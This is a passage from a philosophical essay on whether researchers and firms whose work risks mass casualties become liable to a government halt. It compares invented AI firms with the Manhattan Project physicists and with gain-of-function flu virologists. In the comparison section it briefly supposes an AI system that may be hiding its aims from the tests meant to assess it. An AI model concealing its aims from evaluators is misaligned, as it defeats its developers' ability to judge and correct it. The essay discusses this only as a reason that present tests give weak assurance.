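On the culpability account, the firm is liable only if it is to blame. Ferzan's conditions require conscious disregard of a risk, and the firm had ten estimates but never formed the belief that together they came to 9.6%. It is probably not liable on those conditions, like the incurious colleague who never opened the alarming email.

But the firm's ignorance is easier to trace to an earlier fault than an individual's. The firm that gave nobody the job of combining the estimates still exists, even though the founders who made that arrangement have gone. Collins also argues in her book that organisations can be blameworthy for their attitudes and character traits as well as their decisions. A firm that rewards speed and gives nobody responsibility for the total risk is careless, even if everyone who works there is careful. This is the best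 argument for blaming a firm when we can't blame any of its employees.

Collins thinks a wrongdoer must also be able to be aware of its own wrongdoing. She argues that a firm can literally feel guilt when its members feel guilt in their roles, just as a motorcycle gets its colour from its parts. This is hard to accept. A red engine makes part of the motorcycle red, but a manager who feels guilty in a meeting doesn't obviously give the firm an experience. List thinks there is nothing it is like to be a group agent. If he is right, and Collins is right that blame requires such feelings, no firm is ever to blame, and the culpability account would never make a firm liable.

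On the moral-status account, liability depends on whether the act would be permissible given the agent's evidence, not on the agent's feelings. Each team had evidence of a tiny risk. The firm's combined evidence indicated a 9.6% chance of killing a million people, which hardly any benefit could justify. So the firm could be liable even though its teams are not.

This depends on what counts as the firm's evidence. If everything that any employee knows counts, a large firm will have so much evidence that it is liable for the smallest oversight. A more reasonable standard would count only what the firm's procedures would bring together if they worked properly. List's second condition, which requires reasonable access to information, suggests a similar standard. Ten estimates of the same kind, all sent to one safety office, would easily count.

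On the causal account, it matters whether the firm itself will do the killing. A researcher is usually an indirect threat, but when the people who act after her are colleagues doing their jobs, her choices and theirs may form a single action by the firm. List compares employees to the muscles and brain regions that contribute to what a person does. If the firm builds the system and runs it on its own computers, the firm may be a direct threat even though none of its employees is. If it sells the system to customers who decide how to use it, the firm is probably an indirect threat.

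Thomson's argument applies to the firm only if the firm can have duties. If Ludwig is right, a firm, like a falling stone, has no duty not to kill, so Thomson's account can apply only to the employees.

### Whether a firm has rights to lose

A firm's liability also depends on what rights it had in the first place. List argues that firms can have only *derivative* rights, which exist because they serve some further purpose. The law lets firms own property and make contracts because that is useful to people. Human beings also have rights because they matter in themselves, and List thinks that nothing can matter in that way without at least the potential for conscious experience. According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, a symposium paper on *Group Agency*, the book also recommends giving groups fewer rights than individuals.

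If a firm's property rights exist only to benefit people, it is hard to see how they could protect a project that is about to kill a million people, whether or not the firm is at fault. Liability may therefore matter much less for firms than for researchers. But people also benefit when firms' rights are secure. Investors might not pay to develop a new medicine if a government could close any laboratory without compensation. So the interests of the people who depend on firms are a reason to compensate firms whose projects turn out to be harmless.

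### Complicity and its limits

Even if a firm is liable to a halt, it doesn't follow that its employees are. Collins points out that when she covers her face with her hands, her left foot doesn't cover anything, even though it is part of her.

Saba Bazargan-Forward's work on complicity suggests how individual members of a group could be liable. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from this work, a gang is robbing a bank and has posted Bob outside as a lookout. The gang would have gone ahead without a lookout, and Bob has fallen asleep. The robbers threaten to kill a witness, and a passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which will make the others run away. Bob has contributed nothing to the threat, yet he seems to be a legitimate target. Bazargan-Forward's explanation is that Bob is connected to what the others do because he intends to do his part in a robbery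 that the gang is carrying out together.

Employees also intend to do their part in a shared project, but that alone doesn't make them liable. If it did, the firm's accountant and receptionist would be liable for the danger from a system they had never seen. Bob knows he has joined a robbery, which is wrong however well it goes. The safeguard teams, however, think they have joined a project to build something useful and safe. They share an intention to do something that would be permissible if they were right about the facts.

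Knowledge also matters in another of the encyclopedia's cases, in which a villain holds a man down in a bathtub and offers $20 to anyone who will help drown him. Each of 110 helpers pours in one litre of water, knowing what it is for. Since 100 litres would be enough, no single helper affects whether the man dies, but it still seems that he may kill one of them if that is his only way to escape. An employee who has seen the 9.6% figure and carries on as before is more like the helpers than her colleagues are, and the argument from complicity is much stronger in her case.

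### Who bears the cost of a halt

A firm can't suffer, so when a government halts its project, the losses fall on people. Suppose a halt costs $800 million. The shareholders lose $500 million, 600 employees lose $200,000 each ($120 million in total), and hospitals that had planned to use the system lose $180 million.

The hospitals have endangered nobody. Collins doesn't count customers as members of a firm, so the hospitals would not have to pay even under a theory that makes members pay for their firm's wrongs. If only the firm is liable, the employees and the hospitals have a claim to compensation for the $300 million they lose. The firm should pay it before taxpayers do, because the firm is liable and taxpayers are not. In practice, the shareholders then lose the whole $800 million. If the firm has only $100 million left, the public will have to pay the other $200 million.

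Shareholders do not have to be liable for this to be fair. They bought shares knowing they could lose what they paid, and they would have kept the profits if things had gone well. The comparison with gambling fits investors much better than it fits drivers, who did not know the stakes. It fits less well for a retired teacher whose pension fund bought the shares, since she may not know the firm exists. The philosopher Joel Feinberg recognised that a group may sometimes have to pay although its members have done nothing wrong, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists this as group liability without fault. "Liability" here means having to bear a cost, and the retired teacher keeps all her rights against being harmed.

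Collins would divide the costs according to how far each member is implicated in the wrong, whether by carrying it out, endorsing it or failing to act against it. Directors can't avoid a share by pointing out that their votes made no difference. If a board of nine approves a release by eight votes to one, no single director could have changed the result. List suggests asking instead whether a director's vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that would have been enough to approve the release. Five votes are enough, and each of the eight votes in favour belongs to several sets of five.

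In a firm where everyone acts in good faith, these tests may apply to nobody. Collins allows that members who are not implicated may still have to pay if they have benefited from the wrong or can help repair it. Her theory is about repairing past wrongs, but her point about benefits seems to apply to a halt too. Suppose an engineer's share options rose in value from $50,000 to $1 million because the firm moved faster than more cautious rivals. She has little ground for complaint if she loses the extra $950,000 in the halt, though she might fairly object to also losing her salary.

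List proposes that firms in dangerous fields should have to prove, before they receive a licence, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. An AI firm would then need somebody whose job was to combine the teams' estimates. List's own example is the ferry company, which he thinks should never have had permission to run ferries if it was too badly organised to be responsible for what it did.

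## The Manhattan Project scientists

Most of the researchers and firms discussed so far are invented, so their beliefs could be stipulated. Letters, interviews and declassified reports help to show what many of the real physicists who built the first atomic bombs believed, and when. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme, and many joined for the racer's reason, fearing that Germany would get the bomb first.

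The Manhattan Project scientists' work seemed to endanger people in three ways. An explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the first test would scatter radioactive dust over New Mexico, and the government might drop the finished bombs on cities. The four accounts differ considerably on whether each danger made the scientists liable to defensive harm.

### Whether the atmosphere could catch fire

At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the whole planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, went to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic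 Bomb* that Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures and thought a runaway reaction extremely unlikely. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so experiments could not yet rule one out.

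Teller wrote up the calculation with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after the test. It worked roughly like this:

1. They took the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei as the most dangerous reaction, and assumed that each one released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought it could usefully add to the heat.
2. They estimated how often colliding nuclei would react from the size of the nuclei, which later experiments showed to be too high.
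3. They worked out how fast the hot air would lose energy. Nuclei pass heat to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and air lets X-rays escape.
4. They divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. The reaction could spread only if the factor fell below 1.

The lowest value they found was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air (a ball 57 metres in radius) to that temperature would have taken about a million times the energy of the first test.

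Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they left open the "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They said the lack of experiments made further work highly desirable. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, which covers the history of nuclear weapons, cautions that physicists may not have used exactly this reasoning before the test. Experiments in the 1950s confirmed that the danger was smaller than Teller had assumed, and in 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory showed that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

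### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article about a conversation with Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so three in a million comes to 6,900 expected deaths, and one in three million to about 770.

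In 1975, when a radiation physicist repeated Buck's figure for the probability of ignition, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible". He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

Other physicists seem to have been less certain than Bethe. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to say this. The project's official historian, David Hawkins, wrote in 1947 that "science and common sense" had ruled ignition out. But Future and Cosmos (2018), a blog, quotes Daniel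 Ellsberg's book on nuclear war, in which Hawkins says that calculations before the test had never shown the chance to be zero. The two statements are compatible if the 1946 calculation settled the matter. Ellsberg also says that Enrico Fermi, the leading experimental physicist on the project, did not accept Bethe's assurance.

Ord criticises how the physicists checked their work. Secrecy ruled out external review, and people who want their country to have a weapon are tempted to accept arguments that it is safe. Good physicists also make mistakes. In 1954 a team at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield five megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. High Modernism's *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the wartime physicists on the grounds that not checking would have been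 negligent, and they did the calculations and reviewed them together.

Both points seem right, but the calculation that gives a small risk could itself be wrong. Suppose there was a 1% chance that it contained a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition if it did. The overall chance of ignition would be 1 in 100,000, the same as the careful researcher's figure, and the expected deaths would be 23,000.

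### Why nobody was liable for a fire that could not happen

The atmosphere could not catch fire, so the physicists posed no unjust threat of igniting it. Nobody was liable for such a threat on the responsibility account, the causal account or Ferzan's main conditions. Her second route to liability and Quong's mention of apparent threats leave a small possibility that someone was, but the physicists' own evidence made ignition look very unlikely, and the people who might have feared it did not know about the risk.

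The physicists were unlike a gambler whose project happens to turn out harmless. One in a hundred of the gambler's projects would end in catastrophe, whereas a million tests like the first would not have ignited the air. Any probability of ignition reflected only what the physicists did not know, and it varied between them. If liability depended on the risk a person believes she is taking, Compton might have lost a right against defensive harm that Bethe kept, although neither exposed anyone to a real danger of ignition.

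The risk the physicists took still matters to whether they acted well. If Compton really believed there was nearly a three in a million chance of killing everyone, the decision was not obviously his to make. A government with that estimate would have had good reason to delay the test for an independent check, though it would have had to weigh the delay against the deaths a longer war might bring. But the physicists would have kept their rights, and any of them who lost something by the delay would have had a claim that a liable person lacks.

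### Fallout from the Trinity test

The Trinity test did produce fallout. In June 1945 two physicists warned that radiation from the test might do considerable damage. One of them, Joseph Hirschfelder, later said that very few people believed them, according to *Fallout from the Trinity nuclear test* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Less than a month before the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, to set up a team to track the fallout, mainly out of fear of lawsuits. The medical plan Hempelmann describes in *Health and Monitoring Organization and Preparations* included anticipating dangers to people in nearby towns and keeping records that might be useful in legal claims.

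On the day of the test, 16 July, a monitor named Arthur Breslow saw radiation levels rising rapidly and thought he might need to order an immediate evacuation, but decided against it. A few days later Warren told Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over an area almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. The organisers had overlooked people living nearby, according to the history site Bunk. Nukewatch's *Trinity Test* quotes a 2010 report prepared for the US Centers for Disease Control, which found that New Mexico residents received no warning beforehand, no information about the hazards afterwards and no help to leave. Exposure rates in public areas reached 10,000 times what is now allowed.

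Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, used weather data to model the spread of fallout from the Trinity test and found that it reached 46 states within ten days. It is much less clear how many people the fallout harmed. According to the National Security Archive, researchers collected evidence for years after the test without settling whether the fallout was a health hazard.

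On the responsibility account, the people who planned the test are the clearest candidates for liability. Detonating a bomb obviously requires precautions, and Hempelmann had listed protecting nearby towns among them. The planners could argue they had an objective justification. The *Trinity Test* chapter of a historical review of Los Alamos explains that the plutonium bomb was too complicated to use without a test, and that a failure over enemy territory would have given the enemy the plutonium. But this justifies at most the unavoidable fallout. Officials could have moved the nearest families away, under a pretext if necessary. If liability covers only the harm needed to avert a threat, as McMahan believes, the planners were liable to the trouble and delay of an evacuation, but not to losing the test.

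Under the culpability account, liability depends on each person's state of mind. A physicist who heard Hirschfelder's warning and honestly thought it mistaken was at most negligent, so Ferzan's conditions wouldn't cover him. Officials who sent out monitors for fear of lawsuits probably suspected people might be hurt, though people also prepare for lawsuits they think are groundless. Hirschfelder knew about the danger but reported it, and it's hard to see how he could be more to blame than the colleagues who ignored him.

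The answer is firmer on Quong's account. One of his conditions for the permissibility of driving is that the risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups, and this risk fell mainly on ranchers and villagers living downwind. The benefits of winning the war might justify overriding their rights, but hardly justify leaving them there without warning. On this account too, the planners were liable to bear at least the cost of moving them.

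On the causal account, the team that set off the bomb, unlike most AI researchers, was a direct threat to anyone the fallout would kill, because no one else's decision came between the explosion and the fallout. But Thomson's argument requires a person whom they *will* kill, and since the health effects are disputed, nobody can say with confidence who that was.

### Bombs on cities

The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians. President Harry Truman's government decided to use them, but senior scientists influenced the decision. The CERN Courier describes how a group that included Compton and Oppenheimer advised immediate military use. People still disagree about whether the bombing was justified as the lesser evil. McMahan would say that the scientists could be liable for contributing to it only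 if it was unjustified.

Truman's choice came between the physicists' work and the deaths, but, as in the Arrows case, another person's free choice doesn't by itself protect the people who supplied the weapon from liability. Their reasons for supplying it matter more. In 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging the US government to support research because, according to the US Department of Energy's history, he believed that the German government was doing so. Ord thinks it was reasonable to race Germany, given what people knew at the time. But Germany gave up serious work on a bomb in 1942, and from then on the physicists' main reason for racing was mistaken, though their evidence supported it. McMahan would therefore not accept it as a justification. Quong might, but only while the evidence still supported it.

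Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who arrived at Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he left. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit on moral grounds. On the culpability and moral-status accounts, his record is about as good as possible for someone who joined a race to build a weapon. On the responsibility account, he might still bear a small share of responsibility for his work before he left.

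Other scientists stayed and objected. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before any attack on a city, and warned of an arms race. In July the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to write Einstein's letter, organised a petition, signed by seventy colleagues, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused known terms of surrender. Neither effort succeeded. By then the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, so resigning would have prevented very little, and objecting through official channels was probably more useful. Objecting also resembles the disavowal that Collins expects from members of an organisation that does wrong.

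Their protests did not undo their contribution. If anything, the protests show that the signers foresaw how the government might use their work, which strengthens the case that they were responsible for it. But they were much less to blame than people who foresaw the same thing and said nothing. Many had also joined to stop Hitler and then saw their work used against Japan, so on Bazargan-Forward's view they have a strong claim that the people who decided to use it that way should bear any loss first.

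Most scientists carried on. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some thought the bomb would end the war with Japan and avoid an invasion, which might have justified continuing if their evidence supported it. Rotblat recalled in a 1985 essay that others were curious to see whether the bomb would work, or content to let someone else decide how to use it. Secrecy excuses those who had never heard that the German programme had failed, but it is a poor excuse after May, when everyone knew Germany was no longer a rival. People who justify their work by pointing to a race have to keep checking whether their rivals are still racing.

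### How far the comparison with AI holds

Alex Zhao of OpenAI drew this comparison in a comment on the July 2026 open letter, recalling that the Manhattan Project physicists feared they might ignite the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. Zhao worried that competition with China would lead to similar risks. The physicists were better placed to assess the risk than this suggests. They understood the forces between nuclei well enough to exaggerate every danger in a calculation and check whether the answer was still safe. Nobody can do that for an AI system that may be hiding its aims. An AI developer who wanted similar assurance would have to rely on tests, and METR's reviewers do not think the present ones are good enough.

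The atomic bomb race and the AI race are more alike. In 1943, some leading physicists feared that Germany might use radioactive material to poison Allied food, and began theoretical work on such a weapon themselves. They stopped when they realised Germany was unlikely to try it. Ord takes this as evidence that knowing too little about a rival can speed up dangerous work.

Secrecy also protected the bomb's contributors from blame more than it would protect most AI researchers. In the early 1950s Alexander Zucker measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, to settle whether hydrogen bombs were safe to test, but for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered. If his results had helped build a weapon, he would have been close to an unwitting contributor. Few people at leading AI companies could now say they have no idea why their work might be dangerous, although the companies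 do keep some test results private.

The physicists worked for a government that wanted them to continue, so no outside authority was likely to halt their work. AI researchers mostly work for companies, which governments can stop. However, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries, so halting one project might not avert the threat.

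The clearest difference between the Manhattan Project and most AI research is that the bomb was supposed to kill people. The deaths in Hiroshima were intended, so an argument like the one for careful driving could not excuse a physicist who foresaw them. Most AI researchers are trying to build something useful, and a careful one can truthfully say that a catastrophe would defeat her purpose. But the excuse of being in a race was better in 1942 than it is now. The physicists thought that if they stopped, Hitler might be the only person with the bomb, and few AI researchers can say anything comparable about a rival company.

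## Scientists who make pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. They hope to prevent deaths, and the danger is that the pathogen will escape by accident or that someone will misuse their results. This makes them a closer match for most AI researchers than the wartime physicists, who were building a weapon.

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it has nothing to do with pandemics, and Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) consider the term too broad in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. The dispute is about the small part of the field in which scientists create new strains that would probably spread easily among people and make them seriously ill.

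### The bird flu experiments

In the early 2000s, H5N1 bird flu killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. It rarely passed from one person to another, but nobody knew whether that would change. In 2011 two teams funded by the US government reported that they had made versions that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo.

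The teams saw this work as protective. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they were looking for genetic markers of spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in wild viruses. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that every change in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, though not all in the same one, so a similar virus might have been evolving in nature anyway. This reasoning is like the racer's, with nature in place of a rival company.

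*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". A board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out details that might help someone repeat the experiments to do harm. In early 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. The pause lasted about a year. The board eventually accepted revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012.

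### US rules since 2014

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who supported the pause, reported that it might cover about 18 projects and that it did not apply to vaccine development or disease surveillance. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such proposals case by case.

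In 2024 the government combined its separate rules into one policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that research institutions had already made plans to comply. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped accepting applications for it. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that such research doesn't protect anyone from pandemics and that the public should be able to refuse the risk. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without any new rules.

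The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which came out on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing certain results, such as a microbe that spreads more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Stopping all privately funded work of this kind would take a new law.

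NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that existing projects officials had flagged will remain paused until agencies have issued guidance, which was due by 17 November, and set up the review body. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed the research as paused and listed no NIH guidance.

Scientists disagree about the policy. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' fears that the policy will weaken preparation for outbreaks. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). COVID-19 has made the subject more heated because some people think the virus may have come from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to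 animals.

### Two estimates of the same danger

High-containment laboratories in the United States reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiply this rate by the chance that one infection would spread out of control, which they put between 5% and 60%, and get a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. Records from a single US institute suggest a higher rate, about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work.

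To estimate deaths, they multiply the world's 7 billion people by the share that past flu pandemics have infected (24% to 38%) and by the share of those infected who might die (1% to 60%). They give a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million for each laboratory-year. The 2 million appears to be a slip, because their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits the expected toll better.

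Six weeks later, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with an estimate for his own laboratory, where ten people had access. He started from the same records but pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He then lowered the estimated risk to account for each of his laboratory's precautions.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
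| Starting point | 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | Fewer than 1 viral infection in 70,000 person-years |
| Reductions in the chance of infection | None | 10-fold for equipment and training, 3-fold for vaccination, 5-fold for antiviral drugs |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | The same, reduced 100-fold for vaccines and drugs, 100-fold for quarantine and 2-fold for a less contagious virus |
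| Result for one laboratory | One pandemic in about 1,000 to 10,000 years | Less than one escape in 33 billion years |

Fouchier also thinks a pandemic from such a virus would be much less deadly than Lipsitch and Inglesby assume, though he gives no figure of his own.

### Why the results differ so much

The two estimates of how often a virus would escape and spread differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier's estimate of the chance of an infection is about 2,000 times lower, and his estimate of the chance that it would spread is 20,000 times lower. Much of the gap comes from three round numbers he used, a 10-fold reduction for equipment and training and two other reductions of 100-fold each. Without them, his figure of 33 billion years would fall to 330,000 years.

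Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, call the tenfold reduction arbitrary and object to the hundredfold ones too. They think vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection quickly. They also question what Fouchier infers from the absence of viral infections. By a standard statistical rule, seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is close to the 0.2% they started with.

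Their most important objection is that a single mistake can defeat several precautions at once. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they were wrong about what it contained. Vaccinating people in the secure laboratory doesn't protect people in the laboratory that receives the material, who don't know it is dangerous. Fouchier's multiplication resembles the invented firm's calculation about its ten safeguards.

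Lipsitch and Inglesby's own figure also has a weakness, because it makes little allowance for a laboratory's unusually strict precautions. They accept that a full assessment should make some allowance for such precautions, and that a strain that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people.

Fouchier uses this last point to argue that the danger is small, but the same point weakens the case for doing the research. Suppose one in four strains made this way would be dangerous to people and the rest harmless. The risk would then be a quarter of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, and they say even that would be exceptionally high. Three in four warnings based on the experiments would also lead health officials to respond to a harmless strain.

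### What a scientist's evidence supports

A scientist who has read both papers can't just adopt the figure she prefers. Suppose she thinks each side is equally likely to be right, and takes the higher end of each range, a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year and one of 1 in 33 billion. The average is about 1 in 2,000, because the smaller figure adds almost nothing. If a pandemic would kill 17 million people, that comes to 8,500 expected deaths a year, nearly as many as from the gambler's project.

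She might instead treat the two figures as inaccurate measurements of the same quantity and take their geometric mean, about 1 in 6 million. But this method works better when both figures are slightly wrong than when one may rest on a badly mistaken argument. Even if she gives Lipsitch and Inglesby only a 1% chance of being right, their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory each year still contributes between 20 and 14,000 deaths to her estimate.

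Her evidence also includes the reasons behind the figures. She knows that Fouchier's 33 billion years depend on assumed reductions in risk, and she has no good reason to be nearly certain of those reductions. She also has reason to think her own well-run laboratory is safer than average. She should therefore expect the risk to be well below Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure and far above Fouchier's.

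Fouchier did this kind of research, and Lipsitch had argued against it before. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to assess the risk, and the US government later commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance that an accident in US research of this kind would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. That estimate is for the whole country, so the figure for one laboratory would usually be lower, but it is still far higher than one in billions. An honest scientist could still doubt the estimate, but she would have been warned of the risk.

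### A careful scientist and the Conscientious Driver

According to Fouchier, the recorded flu studies of this kind caused no known infections, so there is no known threat for which anyone could have been liable. Applying the accounts therefore requires a hypothetical scientist. Suppose she follows every biosafety rule, an independent board has approved her project, and good evidence puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year. But because of a fault nobody has noticed, she will catch her virus next month, and a million people will die unless the government closes her laboratory.

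On the responsibility account, she resembles the Conscientious Driver more closely than any of the five AI researchers does. Biosafety rules exist to prevent infections like hers, as Burri's test for responsibility requires. She chose the work knowing the danger, so on McMahan's view she is liable to bear at least some of the loss from the closure.

She is probably not liable under the culpability account. She believed that the risk was small, checked it with other people and had a serious purpose. But the risk still amounts to ten expected deaths a year, so she needs a reason to think that safer research would not do as well. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani 2014) draws this requirement from the Nuremberg Code, a post-war statement of research ethics that permits life-endangering experiments only if the benefits are great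 enough and safer methods could not achieve them.

Under the causal account, the scientist may be a direct threat, because nobody else's decision comes between her infection and the deaths. A virus cannot break the causal chain as a responsible adult might. If a thief released the virus instead, the scientist would be an indirect threat. Her careful record makes no difference to Thomson's argument in either case.

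### Whether those exposed share the benefits

The answer is least certain under the moral-status account. Quong excuses careful drivers partly because everyone benefits from driving, and everyone could also benefit from an early warning of a pandemic. CDC experts have said that genetic markers from ferret studies helped them decide where to send teams. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody has shown that the markers improved those decisions. The 2009 swine flu virus caused a pandemic although it lacked one of the changes that experts treated as a warning sign.

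They also argue that these experiments should be compared with spending the same money on safer flu research or on vaccines, rather than with doing nothing. Only the extra benefit of the dangerous work can justify its extra risk. Frowe's objection to Quong's defence of driving is similar.

Fouchier notes that natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, or a 3.3% chance each year. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories in 2017 were working on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher rate, these laboratories would add about 1.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of a pandemic. If laboratory pandemics are as deadly as natural ones, then by a rough calculation the research must cut the natural risk by more than 40% to make people safer. At Lipsitch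 and Inglesby's lower rate, a cut of about 4% would be enough, and at Fouchier's rate, almost any reduction would be.

The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. An escaped virus could reach every country, but a vaccine developed from the research might reach rich countries first. If the scientist's evidence shows that people everywhere can expect to be safer, she has a better defence than the driver. If it shows only that the work will add to knowledge about flu, people who never agreed to the risk can reasonably demand that she use a safer method.

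### Whether official approval removes responsibility

Approval doesn't remove responsibility on McMahan's account. He thinks the Conscientious Driver is liable when his car goes out of control, even if he has a licence and the car has passed its inspection. A scientist with a review board's approval is still free to choose other work, and she knows that the board was assessing a danger.

A scientist is less to blame if a review board approved her experiment, because she can't be an expert on everything that might go wrong, and asking qualified outsiders is one of the best ways to find out. But she loses this excuse if she hides an accident from the board or knows that its members haven't understood the experiment.

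Approval can also change what she has reason to believe about the risk, but only if the reviewers judged it for themselves. If she tells the board that her precautions make an accident 100 times less likely, and the board copies that figure into its report, she has learned nothing about whether the figure is correct. The 2026 policy reduces this problem by requiring reviewers without conflicts of interest, but the scientist and her institution still write the risk assessment those reviewers receive.

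Under the 2026 policy, scientists must keep reassessing their work after approval and halt it if the danger increases. A scientist who learns of a new danger but continues because her project was approved is to blame in much the same way as the careless researcher who didn't read her test results.

Approval may matter most for who should pay. A government that reviewed the project, accepted the risk and funded the work also contributed to the threat. If closing the laboratory costs the scientist $200,000, it would be unfair for the government to leave her with the whole loss. On McMahan's view that people should share a burden when they can, her share might be small, and the government has a reason to pay the rest that it would lack if she had worked in secret.

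### What the case adds to the AI question

Virologists can name the danger they are creating and how it might reach the public, so they know which precautions they owe. AI researchers may have to guard against harms that nobody has described yet. They also lack the accident records that virologists have. The dispute between Fouchier and his critics suggests that even good records do little to resolve disagreements about risk when each side has to guess what would happen after an accident. If an AI developer estimates a tiny probability of disaster, it matters most how many of the numbers behind the estimate anyone has measured.

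The 2012 pause is relevant to the racer's excuse that nobody else would stop. Competing flu researchers stopped work together before any government made them, while they still disagreed about the risk. Stopping was easier for a small group of scientists than it would be for companies with billions of dollars at stake, but a racer who makes this excuse should at least have asked the others.

A broad halt, like the one under the public rules, can harm people who threaten nobody. According to Huxiu, about half of the 40 US projects still paused concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The scientists on those projects have probably not lost any right. Still, few people have a right to a future grant, and a government that stops funding research only withdraws its help. AI companies rely largely on private money, so halting their work is more like seizing a project's own computers,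 and on McMahan's view it needs a stronger justification.

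## What changes if the researcher is not liable

The table gives the verdicts of the four accounts and of Frowe's view on the five researchers. A question mark means the verdict depends on a disputed point. In Thomson's column that point is always whether people have a right that others not *contribute* to their deaths, and the verdicts assume that they do. The table also assumes that the gambler's medicines do not justify her risk, and that the racer's evidence supports her belief that leaving the field to her rivals would be more dangerous.

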